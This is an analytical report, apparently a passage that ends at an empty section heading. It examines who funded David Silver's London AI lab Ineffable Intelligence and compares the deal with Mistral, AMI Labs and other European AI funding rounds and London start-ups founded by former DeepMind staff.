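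The accounts differ on when Gorham first approached Silver. Kahn gives early 2024, citing GeekWire, but GeekWire reported in April that she approached him after he published the 2025 "Era of Experience" paper. The later date seems more likely because it comes from the firm's own account and is tied to a published paper. If it is right, Flying Fish had cultivated DeepMind's former employees for about five years but Silver for less than one.

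GeekWire reported that Flying Fish wrote its first cheque four months before the April announcement, around the turn of the year. Silver became a director on 16 January, so Flying Fish may have paid before he had any registered role at the company. The firm invested again in the main round, with the largest cheque in its history. The sum was too big for its ordinary fund, so it raised much of the money through a special purpose vehicle, a separate fund set up to make a single investment.

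Chang justified the high price by the size of the possible gain, pointing out that Anthropic's shares had traded at prices implying a value of $1 trillion. If Ineffable reached that value, it would be worth nearly 200 times its April valuation of $5.1 billion, though the April investors would gain less because new share sales would dilute their stakes. An investor who sees even a small chance of that outcome can justify the April price. But the same reasoning would justify almost any price for any lab with a famous founder, and it doesn't help investors estimate how small the chance is.

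Sequoia came in later and with far more money. Silver's departure from DeepMind set off fierce competition among investors, according to The Decoder's summary of the *Financial Times* report. Alfred Lin, who runs Sequoia with Pat Grady, flew to London with his colleague Sonya Huang to see Silver. Sequoia has courted other founders similarly. When it was trying to invest in the chip start-up Etched, Grady, Huang and Doug Leone, a former head of the firm, flew with one of the founders, according to The Information. Sequoia had passed on Etched's seed round in 2023 and had to win a place in a later one, whereas it invested in Silver's company at the seed stage.

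The other investors have said less about how they got in. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* names three partners on the deal, including Ravi Mhatre, one of the firm's founders, but doesn't explain how the firm came to share the lead. Index Ventures writes in its announcement that it questioned Silver hard about governance, company culture and his long-term plans, and that it believes taking these subjects seriously helped convince him it was the right partner. The account is self-promotional, but it fits a deal in which the founder could choose among investors.

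Gorham, who found Silver for an American venture firm, has since moved to Ineffable, where her duties include fundraising. She will therefore help decide which investors Silver approaches next.

### Board seats, votes and preferred shares

Neither lead has published the terms of its investment. Huang and Lin announced that Sequoia had co-led the round but didn't mention a board seat.

No partner from Sequoia or Lightspeed appears to have joined Ineffable's board when the company announced the round. CorpSignals' copy of Ineffable's entry in the UK business register, recent enough to include a share issue on 8 May, lists only two directors. One lives in the UK and had held the post for four months, which fits Silver. The other lives in Canada and had been a director since the company began, which fits Geordie Rose. British companies have 14 days to report a new director, so a partner who joined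 at the announcement should probably have been listed by then. An investor may have joined since, particularly after Rose left in July. Investors also commonly appoint an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote and doesn't appear on the register.

Ineffable may have created a special class of shares for the new investors in May, but the evidence is weak. A British company that issues shares must file a form giving the price paid, the classes of share it has and the rights attached to each. CorpSignals reproduces only the titles and lengths of Ineffable's forms, which run to three pages in March, three in April and eight in May. A longer form often means more classes of share or more complicated rights. A special class would also be normal in a round like this.

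Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them a choice when somebody buys the company. They can take their original investment back before other shareholders get anything, or they can give up that priority and take their percentage of the price. Assuming Ineffable's investors have the standard version and hold 21.6% between them:

- If the company sells for $2 billion, their percentage would be worth about $430 million, so they take back their $1.1 billion instead. That is 55% of the price.
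- If it sells for $5.1 billion, both choices are worth $1.1 billion.
- If it sells for $20 billion, they take their percentage, which comes to about $4.3 billion.

Investors who hold a fifth of the company can thus receive more than half of the proceeds if Ineffable has to sell itself cheaply. These investors are mainly American firms, but they would only be recovering some or all of what they put in, so it would be odd to describe this as America taking the gains from a European lab.

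Preferred shares often come with vetoes too, typically over selling the company or issuing shares that rank above them. Such a veto could matter more to Britain than the percentages do. An American lead investor could use one to stop a sale to a foreign buyer, or could refuse to release more money until Silver agreed to a sale he didn't want. It is not public whether Ineffable's investors have any vetoes or whether Silver's shares carry extra votes.

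### Whose money stands behind the firms

Venture firms get most of their money from limited partners, who may be based in other countries. The April announcements show that American firms led the round, but not that the money originally came from American investors. A European firm's money could also come from American universities.

No single label fully describes the money in Evantic's fund. Bloomberg's *Ex-Sequoia Partner Launches $400 Million Firm to Reinvent VC* (2025) reported that an eighth of the roughly $400 million came from people Miller calls "legends", technology executives and investors who advise the companies Evantic backs. They receive the same returns as ordinary limited partners, plus up to half of the firm's carried interest, which is the share of profits a venture firm keeps, usually 20%.

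If Evantic eventually made a $100 million profit on Ineffable and took the usual 20% cut, it would keep $20 million and give the legends up to $10 million of that. The remaining $80 million would go to the fund's investors, including the legends, who would get an eighth, or $10 million. So up to a fifth of the profit on an investment described as British would go to advisers who could live anywhere, and some of the rest would go to Sequoia.

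Flying Fish invested through a special purpose vehicle, so its Seattle address is almost as poor a guide to where the money came from. Such vehicles collect money from people who want a share of one deal, and those people may not be investors in the firm's main fund. Google and Nvidia have shareholders rather than limited partners, and their shareholders are all over the world, including many British and European savers who hold the shares through index funds.

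The British Business Bank invested $20 million through a subsidiary, British Patient Capital, which also manages money for outside investors. The Bank describes the investment as its own, and it may well all be public money, but the Bank doesn't say in its press release whether the sum included any outside money. The Wellcome Trust is probably the clearest case of British private capital in the round, since it invests its own endowment and spends the returns on its charitable work. The amount it invested is unknown.

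A firm's nationality still matters. The partners who negotiate with Silver, sit in on his decisions and introduce him to customers and later investors work mostly in California. If Sequoia takes the usual 20% of profits, it keeps $20 million of every $100 million it makes on Ineffable, even if all the money it invested came from European pension funds.

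## Who pays for other European AI labs

Seven weeks before Ineffable's announcement, a new lab in Paris raised almost as much money from a very different group of investors. Mistral started out with American lead investors and has since found others. Not every European lab, then, shares Ineffable's reliance on Sequoia and Lightspeed. Funding totals for the whole continent make Europe look more dependent than these cases do, but those totals measure several different things.

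### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. The company builds world models and, like Ineffable, is looking for an alternative to language models. Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* (2026) described its financing, announced on 10 March, as Europe's largest-ever seed round, while LeCun said it was "probably the largest for a European company". Ineffable's seed round, 48 days later, was $70 million larger.

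Cathay Innovation's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), an announcement by one of the investors, puts the round at $1.03 billion on a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. The post-money valuation was therefore $4.53 billion, and the new investors got about 22.7% of the company, compared with 21.6% at Ineffable. Mostly separate groups of investors agreed to the two deals within weeks of each other, when both research companies were very young.

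The lead investors were much less alike. Five firms co-led AMI's round, three of them European: Cathay Innovation from Paris, HV Capital from Germany and Hiro Capital from London. The other two were Greycroft, a New York venture firm, and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's own money. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists the same five, along with Nvidia and Samsung.

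The announcement names 26 backers. At least twelve are European, seven are American and five are Asian or Asian-owned. Many of the European backers aren't venture firms. These include the Mulliez family (which owns the supermarket chain Auchan), the Dassault family's industrial group, the Pinault family's holding company Artémis, the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, the advertising group Publicis and Bpifrance (the French state's investment bank). Ineffable's round had no comparable group of rich families and industrial companies, and its nearest equivalent was the Wellcome Trust.

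The London seed fund firstminute capital also joined. Michael Stothard, an investor there, wrote that it normally backs founders raising $2–3 million for the first time. A long list of European investors can include some who wrote very small cheques.

The European share of AMI's $1.03 billion round isn't public. If the five lead investors paid equal amounts, Europeans supplied 60% of the leads' total, but there is no reason to assume equal amounts. Cathay Innovation manages a little over €2.5 billion across all its funds and has backed more than 120 companies. Even a twentieth of that money would have been about €125 million, or 14% of the round. Bezos could have funded the whole round himself. Europeans could have supplied a third of the round or more than half, and either would probably exceed their share at Ineffable.

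AMI shows that European firms can help lead a billion-dollar first round, at least when several of them share it with Americans, but not that one European firm could have done what Sequoia or Lightspeed did. LeCun also had advantages that few founders have, including a Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and a French business elite that wanted a French AI champion.

Both rounds are also far outside the normal range. Prosus lists Europe's ten largest seed rounds in its slide deck, going back to 2008. After AMI and Ineffable, the next largest is $220 million, and the remaining eight add up to about $1 billion between them. Each of the two rounds was therefore about as big as the next eight combined. (The deck dates from March, so it was counting Ineffable's money on the strength of press reports, a month before the company announced it.)

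### Mistral's lead investors

American venture firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and manufacturers from other countries led the next two.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Lead's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed | United States |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz | United States |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst | United States |
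| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | Netherlands |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics, with two co-leads | South Korea |

ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. It invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's Series C, about three-quarters of the round, and received roughly 11% of the company at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. This one European company invested more in Mistral than all of Ineffable's investors together put into its seed round in April.

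A year later Samsung led the largest round so far. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names two co-leads, the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, the European Commission set up the fund, worth about €5 billion, so that Europe's largest technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. Samsung's contribution isn't public, but foreign media had reported talks in July about an investment of up to €1 billion, according to Kwon (2026), in the Korean news report *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도*. The full €1 billion would be a third of the round and a little under 5% of Mistral.

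Stanciuc writes that Mistral's valuation nearly doubled in twelve months, from €11.7 billion to more than €21 billion. Both figures are post-money, so €3 billion of the increase is new cash. The value of the existing shares rose by a little over half, from €11.7 billion to about €18 billion.

Mistral calls this the largest equity round that any European technology company has completed. Tech.eu's *European startup funding 2026* (2026), an automatically generated summary of a deals database, lists a larger one in the same year, €4.6 billion for Isomorphic Labs, the London drug-discovery company that came out of DeepMind. Isomorphic's round may have closed later, or Mistral may not count a company that Alphabet created.

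#### Why manufacturers came in

Stanciuc argues that Mistral's backing from industrial companies rather than American venture firms matters because Mistral sells AI that customers can run on infrastructure they control. That backing might well reassure a bank or ministry that worries about American control.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that ASML and Samsung can profit from doing business with Mistral even if its shares do badly. ASML is a Mistral customer as well as a shareholder. Samsung sells memory chips, which a company building large data centres needs in great quantities, and Kwon notes that Samsung could also put Mistral's models in its own products. A venture fund makes money only by selling its shares for more than it paid.

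No European manufacturer led Ineffable's round, probably partly because Silver had no model that ASML or Airbus could use and may not have one for years. The companies that could expect to do business with him straight away were suppliers of chips and computing power, and two of them, Nvidia and Google, invested. AMI had no product either, but machines that can predict what happens in the physical world have obvious uses in factories and vehicles. That may be why Toyota's venture arm, Samsung and the Dassault group were interested.

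American investors still back Mistral. At least nine of the 23 investors in the Series D are American, including PSG, BlackRock, Nvidia and all three firms that led the early rounds. About ten are European, including Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Lightspeed, Nvidia, Index Ventures and DST Global have backed both Mistral and Ineffable.

Mistral's five rounds raised about €5.8 billion, and American firms led rounds worth less than a fifth of that. But Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst invested when Mistral was worth a small fraction of what it is now, so their share of the company, and of any profit, may be much larger than their share of the money raised.

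### Other billion-dollar rounds

*Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026), PitchBook's quarterly survey, counts four more European rounds of over €1 billion in the first three months of 2026 and presents them as evidence of the scale of investment in European AI. The companies are Nscale, which builds data centres; NEURA Robotics; Wayve, which makes self-driving software; and Cloover, which finances home energy systems. None is a frontier AI lab. Building a data centre is expensive, but its investors know roughly what they will get for their money, unlike investors in Silver's research.

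Two of the four had each raised more than $1 billion before, in rounds led by non-American investors. The Norwegian industrial group Aker led Nscale's $1.1 billion round in September 2025, and Japan's SoftBank led Wayve's $1.05 billion round in 2024. Isomorphic Labs, however, chose an American firm, New York's Thrive Capital, to lead its first outside round, which raised $600 million in March 2025.

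Of six European AI rounds of at least a billion dollars, only Ineffable's was led solely by American firms. The others are Nscale's and Wayve's earlier rounds, AMI's round and Mistral's last two. This list is small and incomplete, and the lead investors in Isomorphic's 2026 round or the four rounds from early 2026 could change the pattern. Still, these six rounds suggest that Ineffable is not the typical case. European companies raising this much seem to get it from whoever has a great deal of money, often an industrial group or a technology conglomerate.

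### How large the American lead is

Prosus and Dealroom report that investors put $21.8 billion of venture capital into European AI companies in 2025, a record and 58% more than in 2024. But Europe has received only 11% of the world's AI venture funding since 2023, compared with 77% for the United States.

The deck gives two different figures for the gap in late-stage funding between Europe and the United States. Its summary says Europe invests nine times less, but the sums it lists, $12 billion and $141 billion, differ by a factor of nearly twelve. A later slide gives a more exact European figure of $11.6 billion and puts the gap at 12x, as does a shorter version that Prosus published separately. The 9x is presumably left over from an earlier draft, and 12x is the number to use.

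Dealroom normally sorts rounds by size. Early rounds are those below about $15 million, breakout rounds run from there to $100 million, and anything larger is late-stage, whatever the company calls it. The 2025 totals were:

| Stage | Europe | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 times |
| Breakout | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 times |
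| Late | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12.2 times |
| Total | $21.8 billion | $164 billion | 7.5 times |

The funding gap between Europe and America is about $142 billion, and late-stage rounds account for $129 billion of it, or 91%.

A handful of companies may account for much of that $129 billion. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in 2025. If Dealroom counted all of it in that year, it makes up more than a quarter of the American late-stage figure. The table is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about an ordinary European software company's chances of raising $150 million, because it partly reflects Europe's lack of a company like OpenAI.

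A few deals can also change the European figure substantially. Ineffable's seed, AMI's seed and Mistral's Series D total about $5.6 billion, equal to nearly half of what European AI companies raised in late-stage rounds in 2025.

### How much of Europe's funding is foreign

The size of the funding gap is a separate issue from where the money comes from, though Prosus tends to treat them as one issue. European companies could raise plenty of money, all of it from California, or very little, all of it from European investors.

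According to the deck, over half of the late-stage capital for European AI companies comes from abroad, mostly from the United States. In a chart for 2024 and 2025, the foreign share appears to be 17% at the early stage, 35% at the breakout stage and 58% at the late stage. If those shares applied to the 2025 totals, foreign investors would have supplied about $9.7 billion of the $21.8 billion, or 44%. They would have supplied a fairly narrow majority of the money in rounds of more than $100 million and a minority in smaller rounds.

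Prosus also says that American venture firms increasingly dominate these larger rounds. The supporting slide, on who led European AI rounds of $100 million or more since 2020, is still marked "To be finished!", and its percentages aren't clearly labelled, so it would be unwise to quote them. Its selection of American investors also includes a link to Atomico, a London firm. Prosus may be right about who leads, since the slide also links to General Catalyst, Accel and Khosla Ventures, which are all American and active in Europe. But the deck doesn't show how often American firms lead or whether the proportion is rising.

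Seb Johnson, a founder quoted in the deck, complains that the legal AI company Legora, "built by Europeans in Europe", has only one European venture firm among its shareholders. He asks whether European investors are "asleep at the wheel".

PitchBook's figure for American involvement is much higher. Krudy reports in *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe* (Newsweek) that American firms provided 70% of the $58.7 billion of venture capital that had gone into European start-ups by November 2026. Taken literally, that is about $41 billion from American firms and less than $18 billion from everybody else.

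The 70% may not be the share of the money that came from Americans. PitchBook's regular reports track the full value of every deal with at least one American investor, and Krudy doesn't say whether the 70% was calculated that way. That method would count as American all of Mistral's €3 billion, including the money from Samsung, Luxembourg and the French state, as well as the British Business Bank's $20 million in Ineffable. Such a figure would show how widely Americans take part in deals, but it would overstate their share of the money whenever others invested in the same deals.

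The Prosus and PitchBook figures could therefore both be correct. They also cover different years and different companies, since Prosus counts AI companies while PitchBook's 70% covers all start-ups. A fair guess is that Americans supply between a third and two-thirds of the money in European AI, and that their share is more likely to be near the higher end in the biggest rounds.

American money also narrows the funding gap. Without it, European companies would have a larger share of European owners but considerably less capital, at least until other investors replaced the Americans. A politician who promises both to close the gap and to end the dependence on American investors needs a new source of capital large enough to replace their money and cover the remaining shortfall.

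### Europe is growing and falling further behind

*L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* (Saillofest, 2026) reports the main findings of the November 2026 edition of *State of European Tech*, Atomico's annual survey, which covers all technology companies. Atomico expects European start-ups to raise $81 billion in 2026, up 62% on 2025. That would be the second-highest total on record, after $94 billion in 2021. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) also leads with the $81 billion figure.

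American start-ups raised $450 billion in the nine months to the end of September, more than three times their total for the whole of 2024. That was 7.4 times what European start-ups raised, up from 3.4 times in 2017, and implies a European total of about $61 billion. Europe would have needed $132 billion to match the 2017 ratio.

Measured in money, Europe does not appear to be catching up with America. Investment in Europe rose 62% in a year, but it rose much more in America. AI takes about 83% of venture investment in America and 68% in Europe, according to PitchBook figures in Krudy's article. These figures measure investment, so they don't show that European companies are doing worse with the money they get, and a good deal of the American total may turn out to be wasted. But labs need computing power, which costs much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so a lab with a seventh of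 the money can usually buy about a seventh of the chips.

### What the datasets count

These sources disagree about basic facts, such as how much of Europe's venture money goes to AI. Krudy, using PitchBook data, puts the share at 68% for 2026 up to November, while Tech.eu puts it at 18.2% for almost the same period.

Most of the difference must come from how each one defines an AI company. PitchBook used Cloover to illustrate the AI boom, while a Tech.eu headline put the company's billion-dollar round at the top of "a fintech-heavy month". Almost every new software company now uses AI somehow, so a database that counts all of them will have a high AI total, while one that gives each company a single industry label will put many of them under finance, health or transport.

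| Source | What it counts | Period | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosus and Dealroom | Venture funding of European AI companies | 2025 | $21.8 billion | All of it |
| PitchBook, in Rajan and Allaway | All European venture deals | January–March 2026 | €21.9 billion | 61.3% |
| PitchBook, in Krudy | Venture capital for all European start-ups | 2026 to November | $58.7 billion | 68% |
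| Atomico, in Saillofest | Investment in European technology start-ups | All of 2026, forecast | $81 billion | Not given for the total |
| Tech.eu | Shares sold by European start-ups, without debt or grants | 2026 to 25 November | €73 billion | 18.2% |

The first two totals look almost identical, but Dealroom's covers only AI over a year, while PitchBook's covers all start-ups over three months. AI accounts for €13.4 billion of PitchBook's total. Deals above €25 million made up an unusually high 79% of the money that quarter, compared with 67% in 2025.

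Atomico, like Prosus, invests in start-ups and benefits if pension funds and governments believe that Europe has excellent companies and too little capital. Dealroom's clients include Sequoia and Index Ventures, which makes it harder to accuse it of bias against American investors. None of them has an obvious reason to falsify a total, but they choose which totals to put on the cover, and a twelvefold gap is a better argument for more European venture capital than a 1.4-fold gap.

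Atomico and Prosus both put America about seven times ahead, but they confirm each other less than they appear to, because their figures may partly come from the same database. The previous edition of Atomico's report combined data from several deal-counting platforms with a survey of founders and investors, according to Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico's State of European Tech report* (2025). One of the Prosus slides credits an Atomico report that used Dealroom's data.

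### Where the dependence begins

Most European AI companies depend more on foreign capital as their rounds get larger. European investors supply most of the money in early rounds. Foreign investors supply perhaps a third in rounds of $15–100 million and over half in larger ones. Rory Blundell, who runs the software company Gravitee, told Krudy that Europe has the capital, but "it's not easily accessible for companies like ours". Gravitee, which has French roots, raised $60 million last year from investors including two American firms. It had already moved to the United States in 2024.

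Frontier labs don't benefit from Europe's healthy early-stage funding market, because they need too much money too soon. An American firm led Mistral's seed round of more than $100 million when the company was a few weeks old. The Dutch world-model company in the Prosus deck also relied mainly on American investors for its first round. Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round fits this pattern but is larger.

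AMI is a partial exception. Its five leads suggest that Europeans can manage a round of this size by sharing it among many investors and looking well beyond venture funds. Mistral's recent rounds suggest that they can also wait until a lab has something industrial companies want, but that takes years and makes a stake more expensive. At the September 2025 valuation, each 1% of Mistral cost about €117 million. Ineffable's investors paid about $51 million for each 1% in April, and if Silver succeeds, a European manufacturer that wants a stake later will pay far more.

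## What the deal shows about London

Ineffable is a London company because David Silver already worked in London, and the American investors flew there to see him. The deal shows that the city has at least one researcher who can raise a billion dollars on his reputation. British ministers would like to conclude from it that London is one of the world's centres for frontier AI, but that depends on whether other researchers there can raise similar sums on theirs and whether their companies stay.

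### From DeepMind to a start-up

Silver, Tim Rocktäschel of Recursive Superintelligence and Thore Graepel of Metis Reasoning, all founders of new London labs, have worked at both Google DeepMind and University College London (UCL). A researcher with a post at each can teach doctoral students at the university and later hire some of them into the company, which has far more computing power. After a few years, some of those hires have produced well-known results and have an idea that their employer isn't keen on. Investors know who these researchers are, and some contact them early, as Flying Fish did with Silver.

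In *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement about its investment in the lab of that name, Google's venture arm GV describes the best start-ups as "human capital companies at their core". An investor who believes this can decide largely on the founders' records, and many people have built impressive records at DeepMind. Jacob Houlberg, co-founder of Evertrace, a data company that tracks start-up founders, told Chandler (2026) in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* that very few companies of DeepMind's size have produced so many influential AI start-ups.

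UCL also produces companies without DeepMind's help, but on a much smaller scale. UCLB's *Stanhope AI secures $8m to accelerate next‑generation, brain‑inspired intelligence* (2026) announced an $8 million seed round for Stanhope, which grew out of research at UCL and King's College London. Ineffable raised about 137 times as much ten weeks later. The companies have very different ambitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that investors were paying mainly for Silver's years at DeepMind and much less for his professorship.

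DeepMind makes it hard for its researchers to leave. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described AI companies trying to keep their best researchers with very high pay and strict noncompetes, which are promises not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California's courts mostly refuse to enforce noncompetes, while English courts will enforce them if the terms are reasonable. DeepMind, London's largest source of founders, can therefore delay people who leave in a way that a Californian employer can't. It evidently didn't delay Silver much, since Ineffable was recruiting in the month he became a director.

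### The six people Ineffable calls cofounders

Kahn reported on 7 September that Ineffable had given six recruits the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind.

| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work | Role at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | DeepMind | Led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar | Runs reinforcement learning |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | DeepMind | AlphaStar, and teams of AI agents that cooperate and compete | Oversees the science team |
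| Chris Apps | DeepMind | AlphaStar, and managing large research projects | Leads "mission acceleration" |
| Lasse Espeholt | DeepMind | Google's MetNet weather models | In charge of computing, infrastructure and engineering strategy |
| Alexandre Laterre | InstaDeep | Head of research | Oversees research engineering |
| Heather Gorham | Flying Fish | Partner at the venture firm | Works on computing, fundraising and operations |

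None of the people Silver calls cofounders founded the company, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in the Next Web article *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. Silver also doesn't count Geordie Rose, who registered the company, as a cofounder. "Cofounder" here seems to be a mark of seniority. It costs Ineffable nothing to award, which is useful for a company whose shares start out expensive.

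Constantin sees the hires as an attempt to rebuild one DeepMind team from before the lab reorganised around Google's Gemini models. That explanation fits Oh, Czarnecki and Apps, who all worked with Silver on AlphaStar, but not the other three. In 2025, Oh was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research.

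These hires may add less to London than they seem to. If the five who aren't investors already worked in the city (the reports don't give their locations), London had as many AI researchers after the hires as before. But the five now work for a company that Silver still seems to mostly own, whereas DeepMind belongs to an American company and InstaDeep to Germany's BioNTech. The hires therefore matter more to Prosus, which is concerned with who owns the companies, than to a minister concerned with the number of jobs. London will also gain jobs if DeepMind and InstaDeep replace the people they lost.

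### Is this a cluster or one famous founder?

At least four other British labs with founders from DeepMind have appeared since late 2025.

| Lab | Link to DeepMind | Money | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Sequoia and Lightspeed |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Tim Rocktäschel, one of eight founders | $650 million, May 2026 | GV and Greycroft |
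| Inherent | Part of the founding team | $50 million, May 2026 | Index Ventures and Radical Ventures |
| Emulate | All three founders | In talks in September for up to $700 million | Index Ventures and Lightspeed, if it closes |
| Metis Reasoning | Thore Graepel | No round announced | None named |

Silver is clearly not the only one who can raise money, but Ineffable and Recursive account for nearly all of the $1.8 billion in announced rounds. Ineffable's share is 61%.

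#### Recursive

Recursive wants to build AI that improves itself by analysing its own performance. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) relayed reports in April that the company, which then had about 20 people, had raised $500 million at a $4 billion valuation. A month later, Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) put the total at more than $650 million and the valuation at $4.65 billion, and said Nvidia and its rival chipmaker AMD had also invested. The two valuations are consistent if the first was pre-money and the second post-money. In that case, new investors would have got about 14% of the company, well below the 21.6% that Silver's investors got.

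Recursive is the least London-based of these companies. It was incorporated in London and has offices there and in San Francisco, and its chief executive, Richard Socher, used to be chief scientist at the San Francisco software company Salesforce. Of the seven other co-founders GV names, the press reports connect only Rocktäschel with London. In July, Amazon (2026) announced from San Francisco that Recursive would spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud service over several years, which is 63% of what Recursive had raised in May. Counting the round as London's gives a misleading idea of how much of the money Recursive will spend there.

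#### Emulate and Inherent

Emulate is a better test of whether investors will fund researchers less famous than Silver. Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, who all worked on world models at DeepMind, founded it in August. Parker-Holder was one of the main researchers on Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments from a written prompt. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports that within about six weeks they were in advanced talks with Index and Lightspeed, both of which had already backed Ineffable. The venture firm Creandum was also expected to join.

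The *Financial Times* reported a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion for Emulate, while Bloomberg reported $3 billion. Adding the $700 million to Bloomberg's figure gives $3.7 billion, so one of them may have confused pre-money and post-money valuations. The investors would get about 19% of the company on Bloomberg's figure and 16% on the *Financial Times*'s. No announcement of a completed round seems to have followed by early December, so Emulate is good evidence that investors were interested, but not yet that they have invested.

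Inherent is building AI agents that work with people on scientific discovery. According to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026), its founders came from DeepMind, Microsoft and the AI company Reka, and its investors include Nvidia's venture arm. Matt Clifford, the British government's former AI tsar, advises the company. Ineffable raised 22 times as much as Inherent's $50 million, which would itself be large for a seed round by most standards.

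#### Metis Reasoning

Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, left DeepMind in the summer and launched Metis Reasoning on 20 October. His co-founders come from outside DeepMind. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, lists Piers Ingram, a technology and biotech entrepreneur; Michael Warren, a robotics expert who worked at Boeing; and David Berman, head of AI at the technology firm Cambridge Consultants. The company has 12 people and offices in London, Singapore and Los Angeles. Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reports that Graepel is understood to be raising a large round.

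Graepel and Silver have drawn different lessons from AlphaGo, which combined neural networks that suggested promising moves with a search through the positions that could follow. Silver's argument is about what happened when AlphaGo's successor was trained without human games, while Graepel's is about the search. His company's white paper opens with a move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human expert playing it at about one in 10,000, and the founders argue that AlphaGo found it by searching and evaluating rather than by predicting what a person would do.

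Metis wants to apply this to questions in science, medicine and robotics. Its system would store its knowledge as a list of explicit claims, each with a confidence level. Another part of the system would check the evidence before adding a claim, and the system would choose each step by how much it reduced uncertainty. A person could inspect and correct the list. Graepel says that making language models larger will never produce a trail of reasoning that people can trust. Scientists connected to the founders' biotech ventures have tried a prototype, but Metis has published no independent benchmarks. Graepel expects outsiders to be able to test a sturdier version within three to six months of the launch.

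#### How much the labs have in common

These labs all have former DeepMind researchers, and they also share investors. Index has backed Ineffable and Inherent and may back Emulate. Nvidia has invested in Ineffable, Recursive and Inherent. Google has invested in Ineffable directly and in Recursive through GV, so when researchers leave DeepMind, its owner often ends up with shares in their next company.

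Ineffable, Emulate and Metis also share a risk, because all three are betting that something other than a larger language model will matter most. They could fail together if the large American labs reach the same goals first by extending what they already do. This makes the cluster less diversified than one with the same number of companies in different businesses. But the three are pursuing quite different alternatives, and only one needs to succeed for London to have an important lab.

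Evertrace's figures, which cover many more companies, show that 112 former DeepMind employees started companies in roughly the year to May 2026, including 70 in the United States, 28 in the UK and nine elsewhere in Europe. Chandler sometimes describes these as counts of people and sometimes as counts of start-ups. If they are counts of people, a company like Emulate would be counted three times, and Britain has fewer than 28 new companies. Most of the companies are also very different from Ineffable. Houlberg says founders are applying AI to specific industries and that this is "not a wave of generic foundation-model startups".

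A quarter of the new founders from DeepMind are in Britain and nearly two-thirds are in America. These shares don't establish that London is losing founders, because DeepMind has employed many people in California since it merged with Google Brain, and Evertrace doesn't give the founders' previous locations. A better measure would be how many of the founders who worked in London started their companies there, but nobody seems to have published it.

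### London and Paris

Paris is London's obvious European rival, and which city is ahead depends on whether the comparison includes Mistral. The table covers general-purpose labs with offices in each city, with euros converted at about $1.16. It leaves out Emulate, which has not announced a round.

| | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Ineffable, Recursive, Inherent, Metis | Mistral, AMI Labs |
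| Total raised | $1.8 billion | About $7.8 billion |
| Raised by labs launched since late 2025 | $1.8 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Latest known valuations | $9.8 billion (Ineffable and Recursive) | About $29 billion |

London has more new labs than Paris, and they have raised $770 million more. Without Recursive, London's new labs would be only $120 million ahead of AMI alone. Paris has the only company of the six with substantial revenue. Its labs have also raised more from European investors, including ASML, which invested in Mistral, and three co-leads of AMI's round.

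DeepMind's European offshoots also include Mistral, in Paris. Chandler puts the total these offshoots have raised at well over $5 billion, including $3.1 billion for Mistral, which had already raised the most of any of them before its September round. More recently, the flow of founders from DeepMind to France seems to have stopped. Evertrace's figures for other countries add up to its whole European total, so it found nobody who had left DeepMind and started a company in France in the year to May. Paris has other sources of founders, most obviously Meta, where Yann LeCun worked before AMI.

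A broader definition of a lab would change the comparison again. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, has raised about $5.9 billion if the Tech.eu database is right about its 2026 round, and including it would bring London's total almost exactly level with Paris's. But Isomorphic is part of the same corporate group as DeepMind and isn't trying to build a general system, so it is better evidence of London's strength in AI than of its ability to produce independent frontier labs.

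### London's dependence on American companies

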